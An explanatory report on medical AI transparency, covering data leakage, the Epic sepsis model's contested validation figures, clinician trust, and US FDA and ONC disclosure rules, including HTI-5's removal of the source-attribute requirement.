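Some published results can't be repeated on new patients because the original scores were inflated. A common cause is data leakage, in which information from the test cases reaches the model before the test. The Scientific American opinion article *AI in Medicine Is Overhyped*, by Berisha and Liss, describes a hypothetical model that detects dementia from speech. The researchers set some recordings aside for the final test. If they repeatedly test the model on those recordings and adjust it based on the score, they gradually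 fit it to those recordings. The final score then overstates how well the model would do with new speakers.

Leakage of this kind inflates accuracy most in small studies. Suppose 20 models guess at random whether a person has dementia, and half of the test group does. The best of the 20 will score about 63% on average with 50 test cases, but only about 53% with 1,000. A researcher who keeps only the best model would therefore seem to have found something in the small study and almost nothing in the large one. Berisha and Liss report that published accuracy tends to fall as datasets grow, which they attribute to leakage and to researchers' habit of leaving weaker results unpublished.

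In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) looked for reviews in which researchers had documented leakage in their own fields. They found it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The 2022 preprint put the number of affected papers at 329. By May 2024, their running list (Princeton University) covered 648 papers in 30 fields.

These counts don't show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan started from reviews that had already found problems. They write in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that most of the affected fields are medical, and they suspect this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking earlier work. They also think the total is a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields have found leakage in most of the studies sampled.

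Most of the intensive-care experiments that Johnson and colleagues rebuilt used measurements from a fixed period after admission, often the first 24 hours. One used measurements from the entire stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The rebuilt model had an AUROC of 0.98, while the rebuilt models that used the first 24 hours to predict the same outcome scored between 0.79 and 0.91, probably because the last heart rate and blood pressure readings before a death strongly indicate the outcome. Two other experiments used a period that began 17 hours before the patient died or left intensive care, a starting point that no doctor could identify in advance.

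Johnson and colleagues don't call this leakage, and a model that uses the whole stay could still help compare hospitals afterwards. But 0.98 would be badly misleading as a measure of early warning at the bedside. Readers can spot the problem only because the original papers stated the time period.

Different disclosures expose different leaks:

| Leak | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The same patient is in the training and test data | The rule for dividing the data |
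| Researchers fill in missing values using all the cases, then divide them | Code that shows the order of the steps |
| An input was recorded after the outcome, or because of it | A list of inputs with their time period |
| Researchers adjust the model after seeing its test score | A dated protocol and the number of models tried |
| Test cases were used to train an earlier version | Records of which cases trained each version |

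Johnson's and Kelly's teams both reported taking precautions. Johnson's team kept all of a patient's stays together when dividing the data. Kelly's team replaced women whose images Google had already used to train or test the system.

To catch leakage, someone has to read the code or test the model on patients it could not have learned from. Rerunning the code isn't enough, because leaky code produces the same inflated score every time it runs on the same data.

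### Objections to sharing, and the alternatives

Privacy is the strongest reason not to publish patient data. Removing names doesn't remove all risk, and patients whose hospital shared their scans with one research partner haven't necessarily agreed to worldwide release. Privacy is a much weaker reason to withhold code, which shouldn't contain patient records.

Sharing a trained model carries some privacy risk because attackers could extract information about the training data. Haibe-Kains and colleagues point to differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one patient's record can influence the model, usually by adding random noise during training. The noise can make the model less accurate. They also note that genomics researchers have shared sensitive data and complex code for decades under clear, enforced rules, and that the share of biomedical papers with raw data rose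 from under 1% in the early 2000s to 20%.

A company that has paid to develop a model can reasonably want to stop rivals from copying it. But when it publishes in a scientific journal, it is asking readers to believe a result. There are several ways to let someone else check that result while protecting the model, although none of them checks everything.

| Alternative | What it can verify | What it can't verify |
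|---|---|---|
| Controlled access to the data | Who was in the study, and the score if the code or model is also available | Anything about a model that stays secret |
| Synthetic data with the real code | That the code runs, and some errors in the order of its steps | The score on real patients |
| Independent testing on hidden cases | How well a finished model does on those cases | How the developer trained it, or whether an earlier score was inflated |
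| An archived open-weight model | What that exact model produces from given inputs | What it learned from, unless the developer discloses this |
| Predictions and correct answers for each case | The published calculations | That the named model made the predictions |

Controlled access to patient data works best when researchers also share their code. Johnson and colleagues had all the records in the MIMIC-III database and still couldn't reconstruct many of the patient groups used in published studies.

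Synthetic data are artificial records with the same format as the real ones and some of the same patterns. They let outsiders run the code without seeing any real patient's records. A good score on synthetic records is weak evidence that a model works on real patients, because the program that generated the records may have left out the unusual cases on which the model fails.

Testing a model on cases whose outcomes are hidden from its supplier protects both the researchers and the supplier. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on AI Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries and colleagues (2023) had the supplier of a commercial model called Mia run it on a secure platform. The supplier had no control over the data and couldn't see which women had cancer, so it couldn't adjust the model to fit the answers. It also didn't have to hand over the model for the researchers to analyse.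 The first results varied on a type of mammography machine on which nobody had evaluated Mia, and the researchers then gave the supplier a separate set of data for adjusting the threshold. This was sensible, but any cases used for the adjustment are no longer hidden and shouldn't count towards the final score.

Companies can change or withdraw the models they host, but anyone can download an open-weight model's learned parameters and keep a copy. Researchers can archive that copy with the prompts, settings and software, though results may still vary slightly between computers. Researchers also can't use an open model to repeat a study of a closed one. If the original study used a hosted version of GPT-4, running the same questions through Llama is a new experiment. Researchers who expect others to repeat their work could run an open model alongside the commercial one from the start, so that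 at least part of the study remains repeatable.

The easiest way to let others check a result is to publish a file that lists the model's score and the correct answer for each case. Anyone can then recalculate the sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, try other thresholds and compare a later version of the model case by case. The file contains no images or code, so privacy and trade secrecy are rarely good reasons to withhold it. Researchers still need to be careful about adding details such as age or hospital, which could identify patients with rare conditions.

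## How do missing details affect the judgement and trust of clinicians, hospitals and patients?

A clinician who reads that a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity may expect nine in ten of its positive results to be correct. That is true only if about half of the people tested are ill. The table compares test data with equal numbers of ill and healthy people to a hospital where 2% of patients are ill. All the numbers are invented.

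| | Test data: 500 ill, 500 healthy | Hospital: 20 ill, 980 healthy |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 450 | 18 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Missed cases | 50 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 16% |

The test is equally good in both columns. But the hospital has 49 healthy patients for every ill one, so when the test wrongly flags one healthy patient in ten, it produces far more false alarms than true ones. The specificity would have to be about 98% for half of the hospital's alarms to be right.

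A hospital can redo this calculation if it knows the sensitivity, the specificity and its own rate of disease, but not if the developer published only the predictive value without saying how many people in the test data had the disease. A doctor who assumed that the 90% applied at their own hospital would tell patients who tested positive that they almost certainly had the disease, when most of them didn't.

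The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one group of patients to another. They often don't, especially if the test data contained only obvious cases and perfectly healthy people.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells health-record software to hospitals. Its chief executive has said the software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The software includes a model that scores each hospital patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100, updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. Epic released the first version in 2018. It was a regression model that Epic had developed and validated on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

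Epic's information sheet for its sepsis model gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In a statement carried by TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company said that customers had "complete transparency into the sepsis model". Hospital administrators could see the formula and its inputs, and a customer website had information on accuracy and training, but the public had no such access. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher, objected in Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021) that the developer alone decides what goes into a "confidential information sheet".

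Singh's team ran an external validation at its own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

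Some news reports misdescribed these figures. TechTarget treated the AUROC as a sensitivity and reported that the model identifies 63% of at-risk patients. The sensitivity at that threshold was 33%. Jercich wrote that the model caught only 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians had missed. In fact, the model flagged 183 patients who hadn't received antibiotics in time, which is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases.

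Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It also pointed to the 183 patients whom the model might have helped.

The objection about the threshold is weak. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and it couldn't have changed the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. The argument about the 183 patients is stronger, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays to reach each of them, and a study of old records can't show whether the alert would have sped up treatment.

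Most of the disagreement was about the reference standard. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but its definition was imprecise, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

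Singh could describe these choices, so at least some customers could learn about them. But a doctor who saw only "0.76 to 0.83" could not have known that the figure measured agreement with what clinicians had already noticed and billed for.

### A score that depends on when the clock stops

To measure how much the timing matters, Kamran and colleagues evaluated the first version of the model in three ways on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

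| Predictions that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the predictive value is about the same as the share of all stays with sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave clinicians no useful information about who would develop sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria, so the last row describes the usual situation.

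The likely reason is that the model used clinicians' actions as inputs. If a doctor orders antibiotics because a patient looks septic, the score goes up, and the model seems to have predicted what the doctor already thought. Part of the fall could also be due to having less data early in a stay. The 0.62 doesn't independently confirm the 0.63 from 2021, because the two studies overlap in time at one hospital.

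Results from elsewhere support the same conclusion, though they vary a lot. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUROC of Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

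Patel and colleagues also compared Epic's figures for other models with the average from outside tests:

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Average AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

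Outside studies matched Epic's figure for deterioration almost exactly and came close to its figure for readmission. The gap for end-of-life care is partly due to differences in patients, since two of the three outside studies covered only people with cancer, and the third, of people aged 65 or over, found an AUROC of 0.82. So Epic's figures weren't uniformly inflated, but a buyer couldn't tell from an AUROC alone whether outside studies would find a similar value.

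### A second model under the same name

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new model combines many decision trees and uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of organ failure in a patient with suspected infection. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported, based on company documents, that Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it.

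A spokesperson told Becker's that Sepsis-3 didn't exist when Epic developed the first model. That may be so, but the definition came out in 2016, two years before Epic released that model to hospitals.

The new version is better than the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers left out predictions made after clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, the new version still scored between 0.80 and 0.90, so it doesn't depend on clinicians' suspicions in the way the old one did.

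False alarms remain a problem. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy the threshold used elsewhere.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a blood count isn't back yet, so the study excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there to about 42%. A hospital with a slow laboratory would need to know this before buying, and the AUROC doesn't show it.

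*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the unit of counting matters. The study tested the new version of a sepsis model, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model ran silently, so its scores couldn't influence care.

Evaluating the sepsis model with one score per hospital stay, the usual method, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one. Checking hourly scores against whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. In a simulation of an eight-hour silence, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, perhaps because an early false alert suppressed a later and more useful one.

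Both methods have drawbacks. The hour-by-hour result depends on the time window, and Wong, Currey and colleagues got between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour window and locally trained models. But nurses deal with alerts one at a time, so "0.86" would give them a poor idea of what to expect on a shift.

The Boston results also match the invented example at the start of this section. The model's sensitivity was 62%, its specificity 87.6% and the rate of sepsis 3.3%, which together give a predictive value of about 15%. If half the patients in the test data had had sepsis, the predictive value would have been 83%. Specificity also varied with age, from 99% in patients under 34 to 68% in those over 69, who had the most sepsis.

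A model with many false alarms can still help patients if the hospital uses it well. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a single-centre randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis. An early-warning flag in the health record, combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in that group also spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The flag came from Epic's system, according to Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, and the study took place at MetroHealth in Cleveland before the second version existed. Because the hospital introduced the flag and the message together, the study can't show how much the model contributed. Still, the result means that a low AUROC at one hospital doesn't prove the tool is useless at another.

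TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported Epic's response to the 2026 meta-analysis, which was that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. This is true for sepsis, where all three studies in the average used the first version. However, Wong, Currey and colleagues report that in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using that version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals had the new one. A doctor who reads that "the Epic sepsis model" has an AUROC of 0.9 or 0.63 needs to know which version their hospital uses.

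### Which hospitals check for themselves

A hospital can protect itself against a missing or misleading figure by testing a tool on its own patients. Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of hospital technology. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Healthcare Dive reported that 61% of hospitals had tested their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

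A second analysis, *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, has slightly higher figures for 2023 and shows a rise in 2024. Among hospitals that used such models, the share that had checked all or most of them for accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.7%, and for bias from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored their models after introducing them.

These trends are encouraging, but "tested for accuracy" can mean many things. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asks what proportion of a hospital's predictive tools it has evaluated on local data. A hospital can truthfully say it has evaluated a tool even if the test was poor. Suppose a hospital had scored the first sepsis model on every prediction up to discharge. It would have found an AUROC of about 0.87, concluded that the model did better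 than Epic promised, and counted as a hospital that tests its tools. The answers also cover software for billing and appointments, which McDill (2025) lists among the common uses in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*.

Local testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models at all. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reported that Nong and colleagues suggested several reasons why a hospital might not test, including cost, a lack of technical staff and the belief that nobody requires it. The survey figures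 don't show how much each reason matters.

Small hospitals also have too few cases, a problem that money alone can't fix. If a hospital treats 1,000 patients a year and 3.3% of them develop sepsis, as in the Boston study, it will have 33 cases after a year. If the model catches 60% of them, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so the hospital couldn't tell a fairly good model from a poor one. It would need nearly three years of data to bring the margin down to 10 points, and by then the developer might have released a new version.

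A hospital that gets its AI from an outside company has to rely on what others disclose. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 74% of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2025 got at least some of it from the company that supplied their health records software. The public summaries of FDA-authorised AI devices often omit even the device's sensitivity.

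The testing figures for 2023 and 2024 cover only predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, compared with 32% in an earlier study of 2024 data. The most common use was listening to consultations and drafting the notes. An AUROC can't measure the quality of a drafted note, so a hospital that has learned to test a sepsis score would have to learn different methods to test these notes.

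Some healthcare providers want developers to test generative AI devices. In October 2026, provider groups told FDA that developers are best equipped to do so (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is reasonable for a hospital with 33 cases a year. But the sepsis model's AUROC varied by ten points between four health systems even after each had trained it locally, so a hospital cannot tell from a developer's tests at a few sites where in that range its own result will fall.

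### More trust and better-placed trust

Disclosure could change how much clinicians trust a tool without improving their decisions. Trust (the confidence people say they have in a tool) and reliance (whether they follow its advice) can both rise when they should fall.

Suppose doctors choose between two treatments, only one of which is right for each patient, and an AI recommends one. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show what might happen after three kinds of disclosure.

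| What doctors know about the AI | Accept its advice when right | Accept its advice when wrong | Correct decisions per 100 if the AI is right 80 times | Correct decisions per 100 if the AI is right 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 50% | 70 | 65 |
| "This tool has been validated" | 95% | 95% | 77 | 59 |
| Which patients it tends to get wrong | 90% | 20% | 88 | 86 |

Doctors rely on the AI most when given the general assurance. This helps where the AI performs well, because they stop overruling sound advice. At a hospital where it performs badly, their decisions are worse than if they had known nothing about the AI. Measuring only trust would hide this harm, because the general assurance would rank first at both kinds of hospital.

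Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 could have had the same effect as the assurance in the second row. The result was real and the company disclosed it to its customers, but it gave a false impression of how well the model would perform before doctors suspected sepsis. This is only a plausible reading of the case, because the validation studies didn't measure how confident clinicians were in the model.

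Physicians who aren't told whether an AI has been validated may assume that it has. In the experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw an AI's classification of each patient, decided whether to give a treatment and then saw how the patient did. According to the paper's subtitle, physicians "struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions". The researchers hadn't told participants whether the AI was validated or experimental. They think participants probably assumed it was validated and free of errors, and may have followed its advice for that reason, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

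If that is right, users who are told nothing about a tool's testing make a favourable guess about it. But this is the researchers' interpretation. To test it, they would have had to tell some of the physicians that the system was experimental and compare their decisions with those of the rest.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found evidence that clinicians trust AI both too much and too little. Ten studies described over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect advice. Others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing the AI make a mistake, even when it was performing as well as they should have expected. Knowing the error rate in advance might make clinicians less likely to lose trust over a single error, but this is a guess, not a finding of the review.

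Five studies in the review found neutral or mixed effects on measures related to trust. In two of them, reliance stayed flat even though the researchers had added explanations or built the AI into the normal workflow. The review notes that unchanged confidence doesn't prove unchanged trust, since people may behave differently from how they say they feel. These results concern explanations of an AI's output more than disclosure of its data and testing, so they are only indirect evidence about disclosure, but they suggest that giving clinicians more information may not change what they do.

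Clinicians expect information about an AI to affect their trust in it. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how an AI produces its outputs increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. The gap between these figures doesn't show that trust depends on transparency, although the paper takes it as a sign that it does. The two questions are about different things, and someone could easily agree with the first and have no view on the second. The width of the confidence intervals also suggests that only about 60 people answered. Most importantly, the respondents were predicting their own trust, so the results don't show whether they would make better decisions with the information or whether they would read it, which is also disputed for model cards.

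A test of disclosure would need to measure trust and behaviour separately, as some newer experiments do. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports how far 59 nurses and nine physicians trusted each recommendation, and whether they accepted it, as they each judged 21 written cases. The study was designed to track how trust and acceptance developed over a series of cases, not to compare people who knew about the model's data with people who didn't.

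*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that used written descriptions of medical consultations. The experiments varied the type of AI support the doctor had and when the doctor used it, then measured trust in the decision and intention to follow the advice.

None of these studies isolates the effect of disclosing training data, test results or known limits, although other experiments may have done so. The patient experiments would also need another measure to show whether trust was well placed, because whether a patient is right to follow a doctor's advice depends on whether the AI behind it was correct.

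## What must developers disclose by law, and to whom?

Developers of medical AI make most of their legally required disclosures to regulators. Hospitals and clinicians get a shorter version, and patients and the public get very little. The table lists the main legal duties as of the end of 2026.

| Who gets the information | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The full submission, if the product needs FDA review | A technical file, which an independent body checks for riskier devices |
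| Hospital | The device's labelling and, until 28 December 2026, 31 facts about predictive tools supplied with certified record software | Instructions for use, with more facts about AI from August 2028 |
| Clinician | The labelling | The instructions for use |
| Patient | Nothing specific to AI under federal law, though some states require notice that AI is in use | Notice that a chatbot is a machine |
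| Public | A summary of most authorised devices | Registration details, plus a summary for the highest-risk devices |

### What FDA requires and what it recommends

Labelling rules require the manufacturer of a prescription device to tell clinicians what the device is for, how to use it and what hazards it carries. They do not list the model type or the training data as separate items.

The law requires developers to disclose the software version, which papers and press releases often omit. Stand-alone medical software must carry a unique device identifier, which includes the version number, and display it at start-up or in a menu such as "About", so hospitals can tell which release they are running. But the identifier covers the software as a whole and may not be enough to tell which model is inside.

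FDA's documents written specifically about AI transparency don't bind anyone:

- The 2024 transparency principles suggest what to disclose, to whom, when and in what form.
- The January 2025 draft guidance with the sample model card would remain advice even in a final version, although FDA reviewers could ask a company that departed from it for an explanation.
- The August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices asks questions and sets no duties.

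### Predictive tools that FDA doesn't review

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took several kinds of software out of the legal definition of a medical device. One is administrative software, so a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments needs no FDA review. Another is decision support for clinicians, if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
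2. It works from medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition gives developers a reason to disclose, because a tool that comes with an explanation for doctors may avoid FDA review altogether. But the FDA doesn't routinely check that explanation, since the developer doesn't have to submit the product.

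Sepsis alerts show how uncertain it can be whether software counts as a device. In 2022, FDA guidance gave software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. In April 2024, FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the manufacturer described as the first AI sepsis tool to receive FDA authorisation. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model for about six years.

### The 31 source attributes

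Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), filled part of this gap. It runs a certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The office, which was calling itself ASTP/ONC in 2025, reported that 96% of hospitals had certified software in 2021. A condition of certification therefore affects nearly every hospital in the country.

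ONC used this position in its HTI-1 rule, released in December 2023. According to the definition quoted in *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024), the rule covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. That includes a sepsis regression, an LLM that suggests a diagnosis and a model that predicts missed appointments, whether or not FDA regards them as devices.

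From January 2025, developers had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied with their certified software. ONC's guide *Decision support interventions* (2024) sets them out in nine groups:

| Group | Attributes | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding, what the output is and what kind of output it is |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions |
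| Warnings | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limitations |
| Development | 4 | Who was in the training data, which personal characteristics the tool uses, how representative the data are, and how relevant they are to the place of use |
| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the output fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Where the test took place, who ran it, who the patients were and how it worked |
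| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness in the developer's own data and in outside data, and any studies of patients' outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How the developer monitors validity and fairness, and the results in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance |

The attributes cover many of the facts that press releases and device summaries leave out, but not the model type or version. ONC asked for release and revision dates in a shorter list for tools that apply published guidelines, but not in the list for predictive tools.

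A complete card can also omit the reference standard. Epic's first sepsis model could have had a complete card that left out how Epic dated the onset of sepsis, the fact a hospital most needed to interpret the AUROC.

Developers could also mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable: the four on external validation, the results in outside and local data, the studies of outcomes and the two on updates. A developer that had never tested its model on outside patients could therefore comply by stating that it had no such information. This is still useful to a buyer, who would otherwise have to guess whether the developer had not done the test or had not reported it.

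The cards were never public, and patients had no right under the rule to see them. The software had to give access to "a limited set of identified users", which might mean a hospital's AI committee and a few senior doctors. The card did not have to appear next to a patient's results. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that a link out of the record software was enough.

If a hospital built its own model or bought one from another company, the developer of its record software only had to provide the card's fields, not fill them in. The hospital could fill them in, but it had to get the information from whoever made the model.

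HTI-1 also required developers to analyse each tool they supplied for eight characteristics, including validity, robustness, safety and privacy, and to take steps to reduce the risks they found. The public could read a summary of these risk management practices, but it described the developer's general approach rather than each tool.

### The withdrawal of the source attributes

ONC released a second rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), including the decision-support criterion. Developers must still let hospitals switch on predictive tools in the record, but under the programme they no longer have to provide the source attributes or manage the tools' risks.

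The Federal Register text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), makes the rule effective 60 days after publication, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027. ONC scheduled publication for 28 October. Sixty days later is Sunday 27 December, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) and Gayed's *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026) both give the effective date as Monday 28 December. Nonalgorithmic confirms that the source attribute requirement ends that day, so developers must still provide the attributes until then.

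ONC set out its case in the Federal Register in December 2025, when it proposed the change. Part of the case was political. President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI that ONC cited when it wrote HTI-1, and a newer order told agencies to rescind actions that stood in the way of American leadership in AI. ONC also gave four practical reasons:

- Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened a card.
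- The expected benefits hadn't appeared. In HTI-1, ONC had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis models alone. It now found no evidence that hospitals were choosing or using AI any better.
- The duty fell on certified record software but not on other companies selling similar AI to hospitals. Developers called this "simply unacceptable".
- Developers said the requirements were a burden that slowed innovation.

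According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC argued again in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the cost discouraged investment. ONC also said that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. That answer is incomplete because FDA does not review many of these tools as devices.

The cost of the cards is hard to judge from the published figures. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports estimated savings of $108.1 million a year, or a present value of $1.55 billion if they continue indefinitely. These savings come from the whole rule, including criteria unrelated to AI, so they don't show how much developers spent on source attributes.

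The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software developers, said it was pleased with several of the changes, though its statement doesn't mention the cards. The association had asked for the card requirement's removal in an April 2025 letter, which ONC cites for its first and third reasons. Developers are well placed to know what the cards cost them, but they are less reliable on whether hospitals found the cards useful, because they wanted the requirement removed.

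### Did anyone use the cards?

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the proposal to remove the cards. Some argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind. Clinicians might never open a card, they said, but a hospital's purchasing, safety and AI committees could use it before the tool reached any patient, and later compare the developer's promises with the results.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made a similar case in a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). His office had been asking hospitals about their algorithms since August 2022. Many replied that they relied on the seller's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that important information was hidden "behind proprietary walls". Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

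Bonta also pointed to a duty that hospitals can't pass on. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in healthcare, and the rule under it requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. A source attribute gave hospitals much of this information directly. After 28 December, hospitals will still have the duty but will have to ask the developer for the information.

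To show demand for transparency, the letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the just over 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The letter adds that 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, had started using CHAI's model cards. The survey result calls for caution because the respondents were CHAI members, some of them worked for technology companies, and it is easy to agree that transparency is important. The letter also treats the Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies as proof that the company made false claims, which the company denied doing.

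ONC wrote that it had no evidence of anyone using the cards, and Bonta replied that hospitals want the information. These claims mostly address different questions, so both can be true. Neither side offered evidence that would have settled the matter, such as access logs from a sample of hospitals or examples of a hospital changing a purchase because of a card.

ONC's lack of evidence also supports the proposal less than it seems to. The proposal came out within a year of the first cards, whereas the $3 billion estimate covered ten years. A hospital committee that rejected a tool after reading its card would have had no reason to publish that, and HTI-1 didn't require anyone to report how often people used the cards.

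Eight months after the requirement began, many organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model instead of the better second version. This fits ONC's view, but nobody has reported whether those organisations had read the cards, or whether cost and the work of local training kept them from switching.

Bonta argued that if cards were hard to use, ONC should have improved them. That seems a better response to the evidence than removing them, since ONC could have cut the list to a few essential facts, added missing ones such as the version and the reference standard, and dropped the risk-management duty while keeping the disclosure. But ONC couldn't have fixed the uneven treatment of competitors, because it has no power over companies that don't seek certification.

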